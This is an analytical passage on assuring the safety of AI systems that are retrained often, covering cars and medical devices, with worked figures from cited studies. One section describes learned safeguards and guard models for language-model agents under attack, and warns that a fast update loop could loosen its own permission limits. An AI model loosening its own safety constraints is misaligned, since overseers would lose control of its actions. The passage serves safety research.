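Engineers can also make a safety layer less cautious by accepting some risk. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk of a crash sent the drone on the longest route. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 percent risk over the next 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings and earn a higher reward. Because the limit applies anew at each step, the risk over a whole flight can exceed it. The decision about how much risk to accept on a public road belongs in the safety loop, not with the engineers who retrain the planner.

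### Who may change the constraints

If a new planner keeps triggering the braking layer, passengers will complain, and the quickest remedy is to lower the threshold. Cutting it from 43.3 to 38 metres would stop many of the interventions, but the shorter distance is enough only if every car can brake at 7.1 m/s², rather than the 6 m/s² assumed before.

To prevent this, engineers can prohibit fast-changing parts of the system from altering constraints meant to change slowly. The team or software that retrains the planner has no permission to change the braking threshold, the safety layer's sensors or its ability to override the planner. Someone outside that team has to approve any such change, with a written reason and enough time for a proper review. The planner might change every two weeks, while the braking rule changes only after a full assessment.

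Access controls cannot enforce the whole rule, because retraining a perception network that feeds the layer can change the threshold's effect even if no one edits the threshold. Engineers therefore need to list everything the layer depends on and treat a change to any item as a change to the layer.

Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that relax their risk limits as the learner becomes more proficient. This is reasonable during training in a simulator, but on the road it would let the retraining loop loosen its own constraints by producing good results. Safety layers that learn raise the same problem.

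But constraints also go out of date. The figure of 6 m/s² may be right for a new car on a dry road but too high for the same car with worn tyres in the rain, conditions that Traficom asked about when it reviewed Tesla's system. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 metres to stop. A layer that still waits until the obstacle is 43.3 metres away to intervene would let the car hit it at about 51 km/h.

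One solution is to give the layer several braking figures and a fixed rule for choosing among them, such as using 3 m/s² whenever the wipers are on. Assessors can approve all the figures in advance, much as the FDA approves a range of changes to a device. The layer then adapts to the weather without anyone rewriting it.

Engineers need a way to notice when a change nobody anticipated has made an assumption false. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if the environment behaves in a way the shield's model excludes, the model must be wrong. A car could record its deceleration whenever it brakes as hard as it can, and report any figure below the assumed one to the people responsible for the layer. While they reassess it, the manufacturer could limit the system to 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) on wet roads, where a car braking at 3 m/s² would stop in 39.7 metres. The permanent correction would still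 have to wait for a full assessment, as it would if the whole system were frozen.

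## Making the safety loop faster

Freezing a component, approving changes in advance and adding a fixed safety layer all leave some fixes waiting for a full assessment, so the fifth proposal is to shorten the assessment. In the hypothetical case of fortnightly releases, a manufacturer that holds back every version for assessment needs 28 weeks to get a known fix to drivers. If the assessment took six weeks instead of 26, drivers would have the fix in eight weeks.

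*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* argues that the effort spent reassessing a retrained component should be proportionate to the size of the change, but even a small change to the training data can affect a model unpredictably. Engineers therefore need quick ways to tell which of the old evidence still applies.

### Dynamic safety cases

Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) explain in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that engineers traditionally leave a safety case alone after approval because having to change the argument once the system is in use would mean it was invalid from the start. But a safety case that nobody updates can stop describing the real system. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli quotes a warning about "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety" from the inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft.

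*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, 2015) proposes a safety case that changes with the system. Engineers first look for the weak points in their argument, such as an assumption about how busy the airspace will be. They link each one to something they can measure, and set a limit. Software then collects the measurements, checks them against the limits and updates the level of confidence in the claims that depend on them.

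Habli gives two examples of what can happen when a measurement crosses its limit. If traffic density exceeds the assumed maximum, the software deletes the branch of the argument that relied on the assumption. If confidence in a claim falls too low, the software assigns an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence behind it. These rules quickly alert people that they no longer have a good reason to believe a claim, but the aircraft is no safer until somebody acts on the result.

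*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a way to estimate how much the risk has changed. Its example, which uses invented numbers, is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a neural network to estimate its position. A safeguard should disengage the network when its position estimate is wrong. The safeguard failed in eight of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 75 percent. The engineers set a limit of two failures in ten taxi operations.

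Later, the operators want aircraft off the runway sooner, so they let the network drift further before the safeguard disengages it. The safeguard then fails in four of the next ten operations, by the original definition of failure. Combining these results with the flight tests gives a reliability of 30/42, or 71 percent. The new data also suggest that the runway markings are hidden more often than the engineers had assumed. Together, these changes raise the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

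That is a 49 percent increase, but the risk stays in the same "low" category, so a reviewer who looked only at the category would miss it. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and above the approved level. No aircraft has left the runway at that point. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins "practical drift", which can go unnoticed when there are no incidents.

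The example also shows how hard it is to set a useful limit. Even if a safeguard still worked exactly as well as it did in testing, about 47 percent of samples of ten would contain at least three failures and raise a false alarm. A larger sample would reduce the false alarms but take longer to collect.

Dynamic safety cases are also still rarely applied in practice, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people.

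### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, makes a similar idea mandatory. It requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI combines a measurement with a limit and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of a camera that misses 1 percent of objects. That miss rate alone is not an SPI, because whether it is good enough depends on the car's other sensors and where the car drives.

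Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure events that might come before harm, such as one sensor missing a pedestrian or a backup activating unexpectedly. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also requires them to record which version of a component produced each measurement, and to consider updating the indicators when they analyse the safety impact of a software update. An indicator designed for one version may not measure the ways a later version fails.

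When an indicator crosses its limit, the manufacturer can slow the cars down, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. It can then correct the safety case, the software or the training data.

Some violations can be detected only in data from a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. A single incident is weak evidence of a violation, and even a fleet whose true rate is exactly at the limit would have two or more incidents in about 26 percent of 100-million-kilometre stretches.

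An indicator can also stay within its limit while its claim is false. If the manufacturer counts missed pedestrians using only the output of the network that missed them, the count will always be too low. The manufacturer needs another source, such as radar or people who review samples of video. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, suggest monitoring the indicators too. If the fleet has a serious incident before any leading indicator crosses its limit, the set of indicators was inadequate. This check is sensible, but it may reveal the problem only after somebody is hurt. The paper presents an initial argument for using SPIs and does not test whether they prevent accidents.

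### Finding the claims a change affects

Change-impact analysis looks for problems before release, whereas indicators reveal them afterward. It traces which claims a planned change puts in doubt. In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022) partly automate this tracing for arguments about whether a component's data are sufficient. When the range of inputs changes, for instance because engineers have discovered a new hazardous scenario, their software traces the effects on datasets and performance requirements and recommends what the safety engineers should do. They demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector.

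In another paper, Carlan and colleagues explain that UL 4600 and ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, require this analysis before engineers update a safety case. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) describes a way to make the analysis searchable. Engineers tag the parts of the argument and express each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula, so that a query can highlight the evidence that a change has made invalid. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes a similar automated search for use when the operating domain changes, such as when a car is allowed to drive in a new city.

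Koopman (2021) divides the claim that a car avoids pedestrians into claims about detecting them, manoeuvring around them and stopping. To see how the tracing works, suppose a manufacturer makes four claims about a car that travels at up to 72 km/h and needs 43.3 metres to stop, then retrains the perception network to recognise three-wheeled delivery vehicles.

| Claim | Evidence | After retraining |
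|---|---|---|
| 1. The network detects pedestrians at least 50 metres away | Tests of network version 1 | In doubt |
| 2. It overestimates their distance by at most 2 metres | Tests of network version 1 | In doubt |
| 3. The planner brakes when the measured distance is 45.3 metres or less | Simulations with artificial detections | Still supported |
| 4. The car stops within 43.3 metres of reaching the braking point | Track tests of the brakes | Still supported |

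The software marks claims 1 and 2 because their evidence refers to version 1 of the network. It can rerun their tests automatically without changing the evidence for the planner and brakes. If those two claims accounted for half the testing time, the manufacturer would save the other half.

Suppose version 2 passes the detection test but overestimates some distances by 3 metres. Claim 2 is then false. The engineers can retrain the network again, or they can make the planner brake at 46.3 metres, which is still within the 50-metre detection range. The second option is probably quicker, but it changes the planner, which puts claim 3 in doubt. It also makes the car brake earlier for everyone, which may cause other problems. Software can list these consequences, but an engineer has to decide which option is better.

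The tracing finds only the links that engineers have recorded. If the planner's simulations had used recordings of version 1's detections, for example, claim 3 would have depended on the old network. If an engineer had forgotten to record that link, the tracing would have wrongly shown claim 3 as unaffected by the retraining.

### Reusing proofs about neural networks

Tests cover a finite number of inputs, but formal verification can prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a range, such as every copy of a photograph with slightly lighter or darker pixels. The computation is slow, and conventional verifiers start over whenever the network's weights change.

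*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) avoids this by keeping the intermediate results of the old proof. For example, a three-layer network might have to keep its steering command between −10 and 10 degrees. The old proof showed that the first layer produces values from 0 to 5, that the second turns any value in that range into one from 0 to 12, and that the third turns any value from 0 to 12 into a safe command.

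Engineers then fine-tune the network, training it briefly so that its weights change slightly. The verifier checks whether each new layer still keeps its outputs within the old range. If all three do, the whole network is safe in this respect. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can all run at once. If the second layer's output now reaches 12.3, the verifier can still test the second and third layers together. A network that fails these checks may still be safe, and a full proof might show that it is.

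The same approach can help when a network receives inputs outside the range covered by the original proof. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the old proof requires a neuron's value to be at most 12. With a wider input range, a quick estimate puts the maximum at 12.4. That estimate assumes two earlier neurons can reach their highest values at the same time, which they cannot. An exact calculation for just the layers involved gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still holds.

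Cheng and Yan tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera and a neural network to follow a lane. In the best case, the new proof took 0.16 percent of the original time.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse a different part of the old proof in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. Many networks consist largely of neurons that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. When a verifier can't prove a property directly, it picks a neuron and considers the positive and negative cases separately. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. With *n* neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so the choice of splits can greatly affect how many the verifier must check.

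The tool IVAN saves the tree of splits from the old proof, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from what remains. In a small example, a verifier starting from scratch calculates nine bounds. Reusing the old tree reduces this to five, and also removing the unhelpful split reduces it to three.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verifying from scratch for networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The largest speed-up was 43 times. These networks are tiny compared with those in a self-driving car. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and the photographs are 32 pixels wide. Cheng and Yan acknowledge that exact methods fail on large networks.

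Faster proofs also do not shorten the rest of the assessment. If proofs took four of the 26 weeks, making them 2.4 times faster would save a little over two weeks.

Later work has made proofs easier to preserve and find. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) stores a certificate for each proved property and uses it to guide retraining, so that the new network is more likely to keep the property. An independent party can check the certificate layer by layer without repeating the whole proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves the combinations of neuron states that earlier searches ruled out, called conflicts, so that later searches can skip them.

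Large updates remain a problem. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that incremental methods need the old and new networks to have the same architecture and similar weights. A fine-tuned network might meet these conditions, but a network with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, like the one Tesla announced the day before its Dutch approval, would need a new proof.

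Even a complete proof covers only the property that engineers wrote down. They can write a formula for a safe steering range, but nobody has one that separates every image containing a pedestrian from every image that doesn't. For perception, engineers usually prove something narrower, for example that small changes to a particular image won't alter its label.

### AI tools that draft and check the evidence

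Much of a safety case is text, and updating it by hand takes time. Sivakumar's master's thesis, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), studies how to generate safety cases automatically. Fraunhofer IESE lists a project in which people and language models together identify hazards and assess their risks.

Lee and colleagues propose three tools. A builder would update the safety case automatically after each round of design or testing. A validator, run by a government body or accredited third party, would check that the case is complete and its evidence authentic. A registry would store approved versions so that auditors could trace what had changed. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, so it provides little evidence of how well the tools would work for a car or a ventilator.

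The builder could save a lot of clerical work, such as replacing old test results and finding claims that have lost their evidence. Generating new arguments is riskier because a language model can write a convincing explanation of why an old track test still applies to a new network even when it doesn't. To show that such tools are ready, researchers would need to plant known flaws in safety cases and measure how many the tools and their human reviewers catch.

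### Safeguards that learn

A manufacturer could also speed up the safety loop by letting the safeguards learn. This reverses the design in which engineers retrain a component behind a fixed safety layer. Most recent work on the idea concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as databases and other software.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's main model fixed and updates its safeguards at two speeds. After every task, the system revises a set of written rules and memories, including the agent's permissions. Less often, it retrains a guard, a separate model that checks whether an action is safe. The training penalises the guard more for allowing an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one.

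The researchers tested the system on a stream of 1,024 tasks, many of which included attacks. In the full system, they retrained the guard once, after the first 512 tasks. They compared the full system with SHE, an earlier method that updates written safeguards but does not retrain a guard.

| | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed safeguards | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SHE | 24.1% | 63.9% |
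| SafeCoEvo, updating only the rules | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, also retraining the guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

The fast updates account for most of the improvement over fixed safeguards. On 300 separate test tasks, retraining the guard once left the rate of unsafe outcomes at 7.7 percent. Another round of retraining reduced it to 5.7 percent, or about six fewer unsafe tasks. On one outside benchmark, the retrained guard caught 75.5 percent of unsafe cases, up from 72.8 percent, but there was a small regression in the share of safe cases it correctly passed, from 89.6 to 88.4 percent.

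SafeCoEvo learned from official benchmark feedback after each task, but users of a real system might report a problem late, wrongly or not at all. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard designed for these conditions. The safeguard keeps a basic guard fixed and turns occasional user reports into general rules. It uses a rule only when there is enough evidence for it.

LiSA counts the cases that support or contradict a rule and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the rule's reliability. At the 5 percent level, a rule with one supporting case and no contradictions has a lower estimate of only 22 percent. With 20 supporting cases and no contradictions, the estimate is 87 percent. The system remained robust in simulations where 20 percent of the reports had the wrong label. The narrower rules that LiSA writes for disputed cases do not have to pass this test, so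 a weakly supported one can still influence a decision.

LiSA also lets developers set different evidence requirements for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them. This would be valuable in a physical system such as a car, which could adopt a rule to slow down near a new kind of vehicle after a few reports, but need far more evidence before adopting a rule that lets it drive faster.

SafeCoEvo's automatic permission changes would be hard to accept in a car or an insulin pump, because the fast loop could loosen its own limits. Evidence about the safety layer could also go out of date after every task.

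### Speed and independent judgement

A faster safety loop helps most when everyone already agrees that a hazard exists. In the earlier example, a million cars ran a version that doubled the incident rate, causing about 60 extra incidents a week. If the manufacturer could neither withdraw that version nor switch off the feature, assessing the fix in six weeks instead of 26 would prevent about 1,200 incidents.

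Critics worry about who, or what, produces the evidence. Suppose a labelling program mistakes three-wheeled delivery vehicles for parked lorries. The network learns from the wrong labels and then passes a test that uses labels from the same program. An automated safety case could show the claim as supported within minutes. A slow assessment that relied on the same labels would be wrong too, so the solution is to make the evidence independent. Assessors could collect their own test images, have people label them, and keep them from the engineers who train the network. Certificates that outsiders can check would provide similar protection for proofs.

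Human judgement is harder to replace. Leveson, the accident theorist, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because their writers assume the system is safe and look for evidence to support that assumption. A program built to restore failed claims could make this worse by trying one test or argument after another until something passes. It also works only from existing claims, so it won't detect a missing one, such as a claim about children on scooters.

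A person who signs off every update may not provide much protection either. If the software flags 50 claims in each fortnightly release, a reviewer has to settle five every working day and could easily start approving them out of habit. Diemert (2026) notes in *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* that people increasingly use these arguments to make decisions during operation as well as design. An unjustified update could therefore affect cars on the road the same day.

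Engineers can limit the danger by automating restrictions more readily than their removal. Software could withdraw a claim or lower a car's maximum speed as soon as a measurement crossed its limit, but a person outside the retraining team would have to approve any return to normal. False alarms would then reduce service somewhat but would not put an untested version on the road. The manufacturer would still have to wait for some of its evidence, because software cannot speed up the driving needed to show that a rare kind of crash has become rarer.

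## Whether safety evidence for one version holds for the next

All five proposals reuse some old evidence, as even RDW did when it reviewed a single version of Tesla's software. Their supporters disagree about how much of it still applies after retraining.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

A classifier's accuracy measures how many cases it gets wrong but not which ones. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two networks with the same design and data can make the same number of mistakes on different cases. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. Each labelled 78.3 percent of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, but the two disagreed on 10.4 percent of them. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would mislabel 5.2 percent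 of the pictures that were previously correct and correct the labels on another 5.2 percent, with no change in accuracy.

Yan and colleagues call the share of all test cases that go from right to wrong the negative flip rate. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured such flips in language models. When they replaced Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points. Their totals imply roughly this breakdown:

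| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Old version wrong | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The negative flip rate is 365 out of 3,000, or 12.2 percent, by Yan's definition. Sheng and Lu divide the same 365 by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 29.3 percent. Their figure is more useful for a safety case because it estimates the share of the old version's correct results that the new version gets wrong.

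The multiple-choice result probably overstates the problem for a well-trained component. The old version got fewer than half the questions right, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. On school-level maths problems, which the old version nearly always solved, the new one failed on only 31 (2.6 percent) of the 1,196 that the old one had got right. The models are also small by 2026 standards, and they ran without an extended reasoning phase. But losing 2.6 percent of correct pedestrian detections in one update would still be a serious problem in a car.

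Retesting only the cases on which the old version was unsure may catch regressions better on some tasks than on others. For the Qwen update, this would have worked fairly well on the multiple-choice questions, where the old version was less confident about a flipped answer than a preserved one 81 percent of the time. On one set of programming tasks the figure was 45 percent, which is no better than chance.

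### Training methods that reduce flips

Yan and colleagues also tried to prevent flips during training. They used focal distillation, which penalises the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, more heavily on examples the old network got right. The table shows its effect in two kinds of update. The last column is calculated from the change in error and the flip rate.

| Update | Error before and after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
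|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2% → 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| The same, with focal distillation | 30.2% → 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Twice as much training data | 28.6% → 23.7% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| The same, with focal distillation | 28.5% → 24.8% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

Doubling the data fixed more than twice as many pictures as it broke, which counts against freezing. Focal distillation prevented about a quarter of the breakages but also about a quarter of the fixes, so the network made more errors in total than it would have without distillation. That could still be worthwhile if new errors are more dangerous than old ones, for example because drivers already know where the old version fails.

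Yan and colleagues still found flips when they started training from the old network's weights instead of random numbers. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) warns that a model trained further on new cases alone can lose valuable knowledge it had before. Mixing some of the old cases into the new training data helps limit this loss.

Newer methods have reduced flips without eliminating them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies updates that add categories, such as teaching a car's network to recognise three-wheeled delivery vehicles. New categories leave less room between the existing ones, so a small shift can push an old case over a boundary. The method gives the new categories a bonus during training, which forces the network to recognise the old ones by a wider margin. On ImageNet,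 the flip rate fell from 9.15 percent to about 6 percent, and one variant achieved this with no loss of overall accuracy.

Keeping the old version as a backup has the same drawback as focal distillation. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model in three example updates. Only one update gave a clear net gain, because the old model mishandled some requests that the new one would have handled correctly.

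A manufacturer can instead decide which regressions matter most. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe a case at the Japanese company Fujitsu in which they suppressed regressions for one chosen class of car images. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that leaves a model's answers unchanged and only adds the option of declining to answer. The system may decline a question the model had answered correctly, but it never replaces the correct answer with a wrong one. This could suit an eye-disease classifier, which can refer a patient to a specialist, better than a car in the middle of a junction.

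These results support reviewers who reject a higher average as proof that a new version is safe. They weaken the case for change plans and company audits that rely on averages, but not for those that require case-by-case comparison.

### When the regressions fall on one group

Flips are more worrying when they mainly affect one group of people. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate updates to a model that predicts which patients a hospital will admit. One update retrained the model on its original inputs, such as age and vital signs, and another added laboratory results, which 83 percent of patients had three hours after arrival. Each version put the 20 percent of visits with the highest predicted chance of admission on an alert list.

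| | Admitted patients without lab results who made the list | All admitted patients who made the list |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the original inputs | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| Lab results added | 4.2% | 38.4% |
| Lab results added, with separate thresholds | 18.7% | 38.1% |

With lab results added, the model caught more patients overall but missed most of the untested patients it had caught before. It had learned that doctors order fewer tests for people who seem well. This is true on average, and the model's risk estimates for untested patients became more accurate. But a seriously ill patient who had not yet been tested now ranked behind patients with test results. At a second hospital, the share of untested admitted patients on the list fell from 22.6 to 4.9 percent.

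The researchers prevented flips among untested patients by keeping the old model's ranking of them, but this did not protect the group. The list still caught only 7.3 percent of those who were later admitted, because tested patients had moved past them. Reserving the untested group's previous share of the list worked much better, although Black patients without lab results at the first hospital still did slightly worse than after ordinary retraining (11.7 against 14.2 percent).

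A change plan with a single pass mark for overall performance would have accepted this update. The FDA might require a new application for a new type of input, but a reviewer who looked only at overall accuracy and calibration could be misled just as easily. A separate pass mark for untested patients would have exposed the problem, if someone had thought of that group beforehand.

### Starting afresh on the road

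Suppose that no evidence carries over, and each version of a driving system has to show from its own record that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate of *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*pn*). To be confident at level *C* that the true rate is below *p*, engineers need enough death-free miles for that chance to fall to 1 − *C*:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*p*

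*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far self-driving cars must drive to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. If no one dies, they need about 275 million miles, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by that rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

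In two weeks, the 40,000 Dutch cars with Tesla's system drive about 3 million miles with it switched on, roughly 1 percent of the distance needed. They would have to keep the same version for three and a half years to cover the full distance. If a new version came out every two weeks, a million cars driven the same way would cover 27 percent of it before the next release, and 3.7 million cars would cover all of it. Even then, the record would reflect the safety of the car and its human supervisor together.

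In a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed for a more precise estimate of the death rate. In a 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected that a fleet of 100 was unrealistic and that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that the RAND report was about whether to allow a car into mass use at all, not whether cars already in mass use have proved safe. An update to an existing fleet has features of both problems, because the cars are available to collect the miles but the public has to share the road with an unproven version while they do.

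The calculation is a problem for anyone who wants statistical proof from the road for each version, including supporters of freezing, because no manufacturer is likely to leave its software unchanged for three and a half years. It is less of a problem for a fixed safety layer, because the evidence for that layer still applies when the planner changes.

### What developers carry over instead

In practice, developers don't gather all their safety evidence again for each new version. A RAND press release, reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driving to Safety*, calls for methods to supplement road tests, such as simulators, scenario tests and mathematical models. Developers also count less severe events and replay recordings of earlier drives. Each of these methods relies on an assumption in place of some of the miles developers would otherwise have to drive.

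Less severe events are far more common than deaths. In 2013, Americans suffered about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, or about 70 for every death. By the same formula, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a version's injury rate is below that level, and the Dutch fleet would drive that far in under three weeks. But using injuries to judge the risk of death assumes that the two rise and fall together. A new version could have fewer low-speed collisions and still fail to recognise a lorry lying across a motorway.

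In a replay, engineers run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and examine where they disagree. This is a good way to find regressions in perception, but it is less useful for planning because other drivers in a recording can't react to the new version. After the point where the new version would have braked or steered differently, the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

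Replays also need a lot of miles. If replaying 10 million recorded miles reveals no dangerous new errors, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is about 27 times the death rate in the RAND calculation, though not every such error would kill someone. Computers can replay drives faster than cars can make them, so a company with enough recordings could test 275 million miles between releases.

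In simulation, road users can react and engineers can create rare hazards on demand, but engineers have to assume that the network responds to simulated images much as it would to real ones. Flaws in the simulated images that did not affect the old network may affect a retrained one, so engineers need to recheck that assumption for each version. Proofs about one version can carry over to the next, but only for some small changes to the network.

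### Claims that the new version is no worse

Developers can also rely on the old version's record by arguing that the new version is at least as good. Regulators often accept such arguments. The FDA's 510(k) route relies on one, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that this argument and the claim that a system is "proven in use" both come up in the licensing of many kinds of critical system.

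Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what an assessor can conclude about a new system's reliability from arguments that it is no worse than the old one. For a system that must act when needed, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, let *p* be the old system's known probability of failing each time it is needed, and *c* the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. Before any testing, the most cautious estimate of the new system's probability of failure is then 1 − *c*(1 − *p*).

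If the old system fails once in 1,000 times and the assessor is 99 percent confident that the replacement is at least as reliable, the replacement's estimated failure rate is 1.1 percent, or 11 times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1 percent of doubt, because a cautious assessor has to allow for a replacement that never works. A few successful tests would rule out that case and lower the estimate.

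An assessor can be too optimistic even when the new system is certainly better. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the old system had a bad fault and failed once in 10 uses, and a 90 percent chance that it failed only once in 10,000. Engineers have reduced the bad fault, if there was one, so that it causes a failure once in 100 uses of the new system. The new system then passes 100 tests.

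The milder fault has a 37 percent chance of going unnoticed in 100 tests, and the correct estimate of the expected failure rate is about one in 2,000. An assessor who reuses the old odds will estimate about one in 10,000, concluding that the bad fault is almost certainly absent because the tests would nearly always have revealed it. Retraining could lead to a similar underestimate if it turned an obvious weakness into one that appears only occasionally.

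This result weakens the case for approving an update just because its maker has good reason to think it is an improvement. The old record still has some value. Strigini points out that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence held beforehand, so independent evidence about the design, the tests and any safety layer can make a limited number of miles more informative.

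### Updates that upset unchanged systems

An update can also invalidate evidence about systems that nobody has changed. CERRE gives a hypothetical example of a hospital with four AI systems from different companies. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and system C uses it to decide how sensitive the patient's ward alarms should be. System D helps staff allocate beds, using C's estimate of whether the patient will deteriorate.

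The maker of system A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The change is within the system's approved plan, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. But system A's scores now have a different meaning, and systems B and C may receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. System C's performance can get worse even though its software hasn't changed.

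Suppose, for example, that system C uses sensitive alarms for patients with a risk score of at least 20 percent. The old version of system A gave a frail 80-year-old 24 percent, and the new version gives her a more accurate 16 percent. System C now waits for a larger change in her heart rate or blood pressure before it calls a nurse. System C's maker had tested these less sensitive alarms on patients whom the old version scored below 20 percent, most of whom were healthier than she is.

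CERRE's example is a problem for change plans and single-company audits because the maker of system A could follow its plan perfectly and still cause harm. Freezing system C would not prevent that harm either. The maker of system C could monitor the scores the system receives and issue a warning when they leave the tested range, which would work much like a safety performance indicator. Before installing the update, the hospital could also run both versions of system A on last month's patients and count how many would get different alarm settings. This comparison would take little effort, but someone at the hospital would have to know that the systems were connected and that an update was coming.

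### Users who learned the old version

Doctors, like the drivers who supervise a car, learn through experience when to trust a particular version of an AI system and when to check its output. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2019, in which updates disrupted what users had learned. The joint performance of people and AI fell sharply and recovered only as the users adjusted. In a hospital or a car, that period of adjustment could be dangerous.

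Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even an expert can't say why a new version answers the same input differently. For example, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history and gets one diagnosis. After an update, a second patient with the same symptoms and history gets a different diagnosis, and the doctor can't assume the newer one is correct.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that the AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because many changes that require no new assessment can still affect how much users should rely on a system. Sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant information, and sometimes a doctor can't find it in time or it is too technical to use. Because telling users about every change would overwhelm them, Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance, so that users hear about a permitted change only if it is large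 enough to affect their work. A hospital might tell doctors that a classifier now misses more cases in older patients, but not that its maker has updated a software library.

The proposal is sensible, but Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate it with a medical example rather than testing it on doctors. It also depends on the maker knowing which changes matter, and regressions are often hard to predict. If the safety case for a supervised driving system relies on drivers to take over when the car makes a mistake, tests of how well they did so with version 1 may not apply to version 2, whose mistakes occur in different places.

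These findings favour freezing over frequent releases, even if an authority has approved every release. A faster safety loop could make things worse by giving users more updates to adjust to. Training methods that reduce flips would help by preserving more of the behaviour that users had learned to trust. A manufacturer could also save routine changes for a quarterly release and send only urgent fixes in between, although drivers would have more to relearn at each quarterly release.

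## How small approved changes add up

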